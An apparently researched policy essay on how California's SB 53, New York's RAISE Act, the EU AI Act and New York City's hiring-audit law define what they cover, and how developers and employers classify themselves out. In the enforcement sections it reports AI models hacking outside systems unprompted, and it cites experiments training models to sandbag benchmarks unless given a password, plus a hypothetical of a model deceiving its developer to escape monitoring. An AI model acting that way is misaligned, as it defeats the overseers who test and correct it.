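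Counting everyone's compute also causes a practical problem. Self-classification usually makes sense because the regulated company knows the facts, but a company that downloads a model may not know how much compute its maker used to train it. Alibaba, for example, did not disclose the compute it used for Qwen, so a company that downloads Qwen and the state would both have to rely on outside estimates.

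Curl suggests counting all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft and leave out Airbnb. Disputes would then be about the meaning of "substantial" instead of the compute total, and some companies would find that easier to argue about. Another approach is to set a minimum for modifications. SB 1047, the broader California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The travel company would have been well below that minimum.

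### What the compute count misses

Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much various techniques weaken the link between a model's ability and its compute count. They wrote before SB 53, about the EU's AI Act, SB 1047 and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked. But the order and SB 1047 both used the same figure as SB 53, 10^26.

For fine-tuning, they looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model's general ability. They relied on an empirical pattern in which a language model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Random variation in the error was about 1%, so they required an improvement of 2%. The necessary increase in compute is then

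0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or about 14.4% more, which they rounded up to 15%. Ordinary fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute. They therefore proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training, in one round or in total. In the first example above, the two rounds of reinforcement learning add up to half of the original training, so they would count. The travel company's 3% would not.

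| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed correction to a 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | General ability improves measurably once it reaches about 14% of the original compute | Count it above 15% |
| Distillation and similar reuse of models | Similar ability with up to about 10 times less compute | Use 10^25 for these models, or cover every model whose "teacher" exceeds the threshold |
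| Enlarging a trained model | 20% to 76% less compute | Use 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious |
| More inference per request | 100 to 1,000 times more inference replaces about 100 times as much training | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

SB 53 is stricter than this proposal on fine-tuning because it has no 15% minimum, but it is much weaker on the rest. Distillation produces a new model, so on a plain reading the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model does not count towards the smaller one. If the tenfold estimate is right, a distilled model could match one trained with 10^26 operations but be counted as using only 10^25.

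The tenfold figure is probably too high as a general rule. Pistillo and Villalobos derived it partly from cases where the distilled model had a tenth as many weights, which does not mean it took a tenth of the compute. In the experiment they plotted, the best distilled models matched the others with 60% less compute, which would justify a threshold of 4 × 10^25. They acknowledged that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure compute savings.

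Pistillo and Villalobos also described an "incognito" teacher, a model above the threshold that its developer never releases and uses only to train smaller models for sale. SB 53 partly covers this case, because a company that has trained a frontier model is a frontier developer even if it never sells the model. A large developer would still need a framework and have to report on the teacher's internal risks, but it would not have to publish a report on the smaller model that the public uses. A company that instead distilled a competitor's model would have no duties if its own training stayed below the threshold.

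Inference is the hardest to correct for. By one set of estimates, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 if it ran 1,000 times longer than usual on each request. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. Cost limits this, since a company cannot serve millions of ordinary customers at 1,000 times the usual price, but it might pay that price for a few valuable tasks. A legal correction for inference would also make a model's status depend on how each customer used it, which the developer could not know before training.

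### "Deploy" and internal use

The duty to publish a report on a model begins when a developer "deploys" it. SB 53 defines this as giving a third party access to a frontier model to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition covers both paid services and free downloads, so a developer cannot avoid the duty by publishing weights instead of selling access.

The definition of deployment excludes access whose "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. Without this exception, a developer that wanted outside experts to test a model for dangers would first have to publish a report on it. But the exception is the part of the definition most open to relabelling, because a company could describe an early release to selected customers as an evaluation. Japan used the word "research" in a similar way in its whaling permits. The word "primary" makes such relabelling harder,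 because if customers pay for access and use the results in their ordinary work, that is good evidence that evaluation is not the main purpose.

A developer must also publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version. The law does not define this phrase, but requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Each large developer therefore helps decide when it must report. But it must follow its framework, and it has 30 days to publish and justify any material change, so it cannot quietly loosen the test as a release approaches.

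A company's own employees are not third parties, so a developer can use a model internally for as long as it likes without deploying it. SB 53 regulates this use through separate duties that do not depend on the word "deploy":

- A large developer's framework must explain how it reviews risks before it decides to use a model "extensively internally". It must also cover the risk that a model will circumvent oversight mechanisms, and the security of unreleased weights.
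- A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.
- Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, and the state's form must record whether an incident involved internal use.

These duties reduce the gain from keeping a model unreleased, since the developer still has to manage its risks. But the public learns much less. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says an earlier version of the bill would have made the internal risk assessments public. The final law keeps the summaries confidential and exempts them from public records requests. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that quarterly filings could become "bureaucratic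 sludge" if the state does not analyse and share what it learns. New York has the same duty but gives developers less control over the timing, because its regulator must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

### New York's lost distillation clause

The original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, explicitly covered distilled models. Its text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

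The clause would have stopped a developer from training a large model, keeping it in the laboratory and selling only smaller versions without following the law's safety rules. But it had several gaps:

- The $5 million counted only the final training run, so spending on earlier runs did not bring a model closer to the limit.
- The law defined distillation as training a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities", so a developer could argue that its smaller model was not similar enough.
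- A model distilled from an already distilled model was not covered.
- The law's duties applied only to a "large developer", a company that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models. A company that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model would have had no duties.

The clause would therefore have done little about companies that copied a rival's model. It would mainly have affected the largest developers, which would have needed a safety protocol for each distilled model above the $5 million limit before releasing it.

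Hochul had signed the law on the condition that legislators would amend it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the replacement, which removed the distillation clause and the cost test and adopted California's definition of a frontier model. The Cooley lawyers present most of the changes as alignment with California, and *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), by the consultancy MultiState, describes the final text in similar terms. Companies benefit from having one definition in both states. The Reason Foundation, which criticised New York's broader original definition, argues that states should keep their rules consistent until there is a federal law. However, any gap in California's definition now exists in New York's too.

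New York also narrowed its definition of deployment. The original law counted using a frontier model as deploying it, with exceptions for work such as training, developing or evaluating frontier models. It also barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Together these provisions would have limited some internal uses of models as well as their release. The replacement uses California's definition of "deploy" and drops the ban.

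The original law also had a provision, since lost, for when a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model: the buyer was then treated as the large developer. Both states currently define a frontier developer as someone who trains a model, so a company that bought a finished one and did no further training would apparently not qualify.

New York added a safeguard that California lacks. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before they build, release or run a frontier model in New York, and the state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. A company that decides the law does not apply to it will be missing from the list, so competitors, journalists and officials can question its decision. But the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with more than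 $500 million in revenue.

### Who can change the definitions

Earlier versions of SB 53 let California's attorney general issue regulations to adjust which developers the law covered. Legislators removed this power in September 2025, and the Assembly committee lists the change among those made to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and make recommendations to the Legislature. The law doesn't let the department update the definitions itself, although Curl writes as if it does.

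The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until the end of May 2026, and the state's register of agency reports still listed no report in August (California Agency Reports, *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). Even if the department recommends a change on time, the legislature would have to pass a bill and the governor would have to sign it. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after they are signed, so a new definition would probably not apply before 2028.

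The law also influences what the department is likely to recommend. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. It must also align with any federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes. These criteria are sensible, but they favour a single compute figure. A rule that counted a teacher model's compute would be more complicated and harder to verify, and one that counted inference would not let developers know before training whether they were covered. So the department may recognise the gaps but find it difficult to recommend closing them.

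Keeping the decision with legislators has advantages. The definitions determine which companies face penalties, and a company planning a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars wants to know that an official cannot change the rule halfway through. But it is slower, and a yearly report to the Legislature is a weak version of the updating mechanisms that Newsom's expert group had recommended.

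New York's regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, has somewhat more power. It may adopt rules to implement the law, which could let it settle questions such as whose compute counts when one company modifies another's model. It probably could not change the 10^26 threshold by rule, because the power to implement a statute does not usually include the power to rewrite its definitions. From 2028, its annual report must also include any changes it recommends.

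### Why the laws are so narrow

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned in his veto message that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". SB 53 has the same compute threshold and adds a revenue test, so this objection applies to it even more strongly. But SB 53 places a lighter burden on the companies it covers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it dropped the most controversial parts of SB 1047, including a duty to be able to shut a model down completely and safety requirements that applied before training.

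The Legislature said it kept the scope narrow to follow the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be necessary. The developer Anthropic supported the bill partly because it focused on large companies. Lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill, according to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). In the bill's last weeks, legislators raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

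Some opponents argued that the bill covered too little. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that it should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, since small companies such as DeepSeek can build powerful models. Newsom's expert group had also warned that general tests of company size can miss small developers and cover large companies that are only experimenting with AI. The objection has merit, though the trade groups also asked for lighter penalties and a 60-day period to correct violations. Legislators partly addressed the objection by giving smaller frontier developers a few duties but no penalties.

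The law's narrow scope makes it easier to administer. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported outside estimates that only a few models had passed the compute threshold, so officials could in principle examine each company closely. But ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's whistleblower protection, like its other duties, applies only to frontier developers. An employee who reports that a company has undercounted its compute is therefore protected by SB 53 only if the company really is a frontier developer, though California's general whistleblower law may still apply.

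### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company denied (Nolan, 2026). A larger test came later that year, when AI models hacked outside systems without anyone instructing them to. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack by OpenAI's model, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and SB 1047, considers that a mistake.

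The definition of a "critical safety incident" probably explains much of this gap. An incident usually qualifies only if it causes death or injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model breaking into another company's systems without hurting anyone does not meet this standard. The break-in could still qualify if the model had deceived its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. In the September 2025 amendments, legislators limited some of these categories to incidents that cause actual harm. The compute threshold was not the obstacle, and neither was the definition of "deploy", because the duty to report incidents also covers internal use.

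The attorney general, Rob Bonta, used other powers. His office opened a formal investigation in August into an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

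Public nuisance is a broad standard, much older than AI, that a court can apply without deciding how many operations went into a model or whether OpenAI had deployed it. SB 53 leaves room for such claims by making its duties additional to those under other laws, so a company outside its definitions must still follow the rest of California law. New York's law has the same provision. The drawback is one that Kaplow identified in standards generally. OpenAI will not learn whether its testing was a nuisance until a judge or jury decides, and other developers will have little guidance before then.

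## The EU AI Act: a threshold that regulators can look behind

Under California's definition, a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The EU's AI Act also sets a threshold for training compute, but a developer above it can try to show that its model does not belong in the strictest category. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also put a model below the threshold into that category. The Commission does this work through its AI Office.

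### Two compute figures

The Act places duties on the "provider" of a model, usually the company that develops it and brings it to the EU market. Providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though these duties are somewhat lighter for open-source models. If a model carries "systemic risk", its provider must also test for dangers and reduce them, secure the model, and report serious incidents.

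The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that is general enough to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Under the European Commission's guidelines of 18 July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 8 billion weights reaches that figure after about 2 trillion tokens. The test is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech can exceed 10^23 operations and still be too narrow, and a model below the figure can be general enough to count.

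The EU AI Act classes a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 51*). The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider has to show why the presumption is wrong, so the Commission does not have to test the model first. BIS shifted the burden in a similar way when it made chip factories presume that an advanced processor was a restricted one.

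According to the Act's recitals, which explain its clauses, the compute total includes fine-tuning, generating synthetic training data, and other work meant to improve the model before deployment. This covers part of the compute used in distillation, since the text that a large model generates to train a smaller one is synthetic data. The recitals do not mention the compute used to train the large model itself.

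### Arguing a model out and pulling one in

According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations may contest the classification by sending the Commission "sufficiently substantiated arguments". These must show that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risks. If the Commission rejects them, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for new reasons. The argument should get easier as a model ages, because the Commission ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", and a run of 10^25 operations that was exceptional in 2023 is now ordinary for a large developer.

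The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users, among other things. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which Newsom's expert group counted as a frontier model, was probably far below California's threshold and also below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Commission could have designated it anyway by finding that it was as capable as the leading models.

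Developers below 10^25 operations cannot rely on the number alone either. Because capability is the real condition, a provider must notify the Commission when its model reaches the compute threshold or has high-impact capabilities, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*. A company that trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations therefore has to judge for itself whether the model matches the most advanced models. The Commission has kept broad leeway over what "the most advanced models" means, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) points out.

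The Commission can also change the 10^25 figure, or add benchmarks to it, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each have three months to object and can extend that to six. This process is slower than a BIS rule but much faster than a new Californian statute. It also lets the Commission change a legal definition, which the Federal Reserve had no authority to do in *Dimension*.

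### When notice is due

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will. For compute, the two weeks usually start before the model meets the condition. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the compute in advance. A company that reserves chips for a run of 5 × 10^25 operations knows before the run starts that it will exceed the compute threshold.

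California's "intends to use" clause also takes effect early, but the developer has no duty to tell anyone that the law now covers it. In the EU, the developer must report its own classification to the regulator. A company that doesn't report risks having the Commission learn about the model in some other way and designate it.

### Who answers for a modified model

The Californian statute left open whether a travel company that fine-tunes someone else's large model becomes a frontier developer. The July 2025 guidelines are clearer. Someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

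In the earlier example, the original model took 9.8 × 10^25 operations and the travel company added 3 × 10^24. A third of the original is about 3.3 × 10^25, so the company used less than a tenth of what would make it a provider. If it cannot find out how much compute the original took, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold:

| What the modifier knows | Limit on the modification | The company's 3 × 10^24 operations |
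|---|---|---|
| The original took 9.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9% of the limit |
| Compute unknown, original has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 90% of the limit |
| Compute unknown, original has no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 90 times the limit |

The substitute figures help companies that build on models whose makers, like Alibaba, do not disclose their compute. They also give modifiers a reason to find out the true total, because those who don't know it can face a much lower limit.

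A company whose modification crosses the threshold takes on duties only for that modification, so it documents the compute and data it added. However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says that if the model has systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk obligations, including notifying the Commission. When the original model's compute is known, few companies will cross the threshold by accident, because a third of the compute for a large training run is still a very large amount. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

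The original developer cannot use the one-third rule. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the developer's own later changes remain part of the same model's lifecycle and never produce a new model. Two specialised copies that each stay below California's threshold would therefore count as one model in the EU.

The one-third allowance is generous, at more than twice the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed. Unrelated companies could also improve a model in turn, each staying below its limit. The guidelines leave some room to deal with this, because the legal question is whether the model has undergone a "significant change" in generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is only an indication of that.

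If whoever modifies a model does not count as its provider, the original developer normally remains responsible for it. The developer can avoid this by explicitly excluding the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU takes over the provider's duties.

### Out of scope, exempt, or in a lighter category

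Yew and colleagues sorted the ways around the Act by how much a firm would gain: escaping the Act altogether, qualifying for an exemption, or remaining covered in a category with lighter duties. These were predictions, and little of this had yet been observed. No court had interpreted the Act, and the researchers accepted that some strategies might prove implausible.

A firm outside the EU could try to escape the Act altogether by running its AI system abroad and giving the results to its own staff there, who would then make decisions about people in the EU. The Act covers foreign firms where the system's output "is used in the Union", and the firm would argue that only a human decision had reached the EU. This argument looks weak, because a recital extends the Act to output intended for use in the EU, expressly to prevent circumvention. Yew and colleagues acknowledge the recital but think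 the human step could still make it unclear what the AI produced.

The research exemption covers AI that a firm develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". It does not clearly exclude commercial research, so a firm could describe product development as scientific research and later use the results, such as datasets, in products. However, "sole purpose" is a stricter test than the "primary purpose" in California's definition of deployment, and any product that reaches the market loses the exemption.

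A related exclusion covers research and prototyping before a model goes on the market. The Act also generally excludes purely internal use, unless that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. California's duties therefore go further for a powerful model that stays inside the company.

The Act has two open-source exemptions. The first covers open-source AI systems unless they are prohibited, high-risk or subject to the Act's transparency rules. The second frees providers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of training data. This second exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

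The Act did not define a free and open-source licence, so Yew and colleagues warned of "open-washing", where a company claims the exemption while withholding documentation or attaching restrictive terms. The guidelines released a month later dealt with part of this problem. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a provider loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it collects personal data in exchange for access, unless the data is used only for security. A model that is free to download but too expensive for most firms to run would apparently still qualify.

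Many AI systems for schools are high-risk under the Act. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could seek lighter duties by presenting such a product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in classrooms. Since July 2026, however, the AI Office has supervised both a model and most systems that the same corporate group builds on it, so the company would probably have to defend both descriptions to the same officials.

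### Judging one's own system not to be high-risk

The Act lists uses of AI that are normally high-risk, in areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and migration. Under Article 6(3), the provider of a listed system can decide that it does not pose a significant risk and so escape the main requirements. The system must do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
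- improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
- detect departures from earlier decisions, such as a teacher's unusual marks, without replacing human review
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating the files

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. A seller of recruitment software that scores applicants therefore cannot avoid that classification by calling the score preparation for the recruiter's decision. The classification is less clear for software that summarises asylum applications for an official. Its maker could call this preparation, but a summary that leaves out an important fact could decide the case.

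The provider must document its assessment before it sells the system and register the system in a public EU database. National authorities can ask for the assessment and carry out their own. They can fine a provider if they find that it misclassified its system to get around the requirements. This anti-avoidance rule is narrow, since officials must establish the provider's purpose as well as its mistake.

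In late 2025 the Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. It would have abolished registration for these self-exempted systems. Parliament and the Council restored the requirement but simplified the form, according to the legal briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for the exemption or list the countries where they sell the system. They still have to state which of the four conditions they rely on.

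*AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the shorter entries will make it hard to track AI systems across member states. Losing the summary may matter more for reclassification, because an outsider will see that a company called its asylum software "preparatory" but not why, and will have to persuade a national authority to ask the company.

The omnibus also postponed the rules for listed systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how Article 6(3) works in practice. Systems already on the market by then stay outside the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company can therefore release a system in November 2027 and keep selling that model afterwards. In the 1987 banking law, Congress avoided a rush to qualify by choosing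 a cut-off date that had already passed, whereas the EU gave companies 16 more months to release systems before the cut-off.

Another change affects AI in regulated products such as medical devices, where a "safety component" can be high-risk. Whether a component has a safety function now depends on its intended purpose, which the provider determines, much as a maker of pipe tobacco writes its own label. As a safeguard, the legislators provided that a component still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider calls it.

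Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real", mainly a way to gain time. That description seems fair for self-assessment, since the test and the duty to document have not changed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models were not delayed. Providers have had duties since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained power to enforce them. It can demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler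 describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public designation of a model below 10^25 and no public decision on a provider's challenge to the presumption. The omnibus left the classification rules for general-purpose models unchanged, and there was no sign of a replacement for the 2025 guidelines. But the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the 10^25 threshold as "currently under review".

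The Commission's awareness of events has been weaker than its powers. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers, but it could already receive incident reports.

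### Flexibility, certainty and 36 officials

Companies can reasonably complain that the Act's flexibility makes their obligations hard to predict. A developer planning a run of 8 × 10^24 operations can't be sure which duties will apply, because they depend on how its model compares with others when it is finished. The guidelines give some help, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that they are not binding, even though the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A court could read the Act differently.

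However, the uncertainty is smaller than in the tax cases. A provider in the EU can put its arguments to the Commission at the start, whereas Liberty Global learned whether the economic substance doctrine applied only after it had claimed its deduction. Very few developers train models that could plausibly match the best in the world, and those that do run extensive tests and know roughly how their models compare. For a company well above 10^25 or well below the frontier, the compute threshold determines the classification in practice.

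Capacity is the more serious problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers began. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The omnibus promises the AI Office "adequate resources" subject to the normal budget procedure, so it guarantees no money. National authorities, which will check most self-assessments of high-risk systems, are also behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their official contact points.

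A small staff can manage the presumption, because providers have to come forward and make their case. Designation takes much more work, because officials have to notice a model that nobody reported, test it, compare it with the leading models and defend the decision in court. The provider also has an advantage in disputes about what a model can do. Yew and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers trained models to underperform on a benchmark unless the prompt contained a password, and compare this to the software that Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests. The Commission's power to access models helps if it has staff who can look for such tricks.

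The Act's main advantage over California's law therefore depends on its least tested power, the Commission's ability to designate models below the threshold. If the Commission never uses it, developers will come to treat 10^25 as a fixed line, and a distilled model just below that line will avoid the stricter duties, as it would in California. Designation could matter more if the review of the threshold raises it to 10^26. The higher figure would relieve the AI Office of many models that are no longer near the frontier, but every capable model between the two figures would escape the presumption, and officials would have to find and designate each one.

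## Companies that classify themselves: New York City's hiring law and AI release labels

The European Commission can overrule a developer that misclassifies its own model, but it is too early to know how often it will. New York City's Local Law 144, an older and smaller law, offers better evidence. It has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 5 July 2023, and each employer decides for itself, at least at first, whether its software is such a tool. Researchers and state auditors have since checked what employers did. AI developers have similarly decided whether their own safety promises covered a new model, and their answers have depended on words such as "frontier" and "experimental".

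### What the hiring law covers

Under New York City's hiring law, an employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" unless it has had the tool audited for bias within the past year, published information about the audit and notified job candidates. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls the law one of the first in the world to require an independent bias audit of any algorithmic system.

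The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most favoured group. If a tool selects 50 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though this might lead to a discrimination claim. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city also left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

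The law covers a tool if it uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and if employers use this output to "substantially assist or replace" their own discretionary decisions. Most software that ranks applicants meets the first condition, so the law's reach depends mainly on the second.

In its 2023 rules, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined "substantially assist" narrowly. An employer is covered only if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people. A score that makes up 30% of a decision substantially assists it in the ordinary sense, but not under the rules if another criterion counts for at least as much.

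Suppose an employer gives 35% of the weight to an interview, 35% to experience and 30% to the software's score:

| Candidate | Interview | Experience | Software | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 40 | 68.0 |
| B | 78 | 80 | 90 | 82.3 |

Without the software, A would have won narrowly. With it, B wins by 14 points. The software has the smallest weight, but it changes the result because the candidates barely differ on anything else. Someone could argue that the software overruled the other criteria. The employer would answer that nobody had reached a conclusion before adding up the scores.

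The narrow reading is defensible because an employer can check its own weights in advance, while nobody can know beforehand how much influence a score will have. A broad reading might also have required audits of simple keyword filters at small firms. But the narrow reading gave employers two easy ways to avoid the law. They could keep their process and say that recruiters merely "consider" the score, which is relabelling, or they could lower the score's formal weight, which is redesign. In *Dimension* the Federal Reserve lost in court because it had widened a definition. An agency that narrows one is much less likely to be sued, since the companies it regulates have no reason to complain.

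### What a missing audit can show

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers during the law's first year. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* cites a separate count of 19 published audits in the law's first six months, and calls employers' discretion over whether the law covers them "unfettered".

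The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some of them probably used no such software, and others used it without giving it enough weight to be covered. A few may have posted an audit where the students did not find it. In each of these cases an outsider finds no audit, just as in a real violation. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

The size of the uncertainty is easy to work out. If N of the 391 employers were covered, and the 18 with audits were among them, the share of covered employers in breach was

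1 − 18/N.

If the law covered only 20 employers, 10% of them were in breach, but if it covered 200, 91% were. The study doesn't show which figure is closer, because only the employers know how many the law covered.

The published audits may also be a biased sample. Nearly all of them reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb for fairness in American discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, but an employer that gets a bad result can also decide that the law doesn't cover its tool and leave the audit unpublished, so the worst results may be missing from the public record.

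### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that DiNapoli's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the city had missed, while the city had found one.

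Part of the failure was therefore a lack of effort, since people who looked harder found more cases, though the 17 they found are only possible violations. The definition was still an obstacle. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed no AI use and posted no audit. The department also did little checking on its own initiative, so it relied for much of its enforcement on complaints from applicants, who often did not know that software had screened them.

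The department promised to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Lawyers and consultants told employers to expect stricter enforcement in 2026, but how much had changed was still unclear in early December. In August, DiNapoli's office raised a similar concern about the city's own use of AI, because the city relies on its agencies to report which tools they use (City & State, 2026). A city spokesperson answered that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, which is an improvement but doesn't show how many are missing.

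Employers have little reason to classify themselves as covered by New York City's hiring law. The penalty for violating it is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so the total could grow, but only if someone notices the violations. An employer that complies and publishes a poor audit gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit.

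The simplest fix would keep the definition and require any employer that uses scoring software but believes the law does not apply to say so in writing and state how much weight it gives the score. Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act similarly makes providers register systems they have judged not to be high-risk. An employer could still lie or make a mistake, but there would be a document to check.

### GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model"

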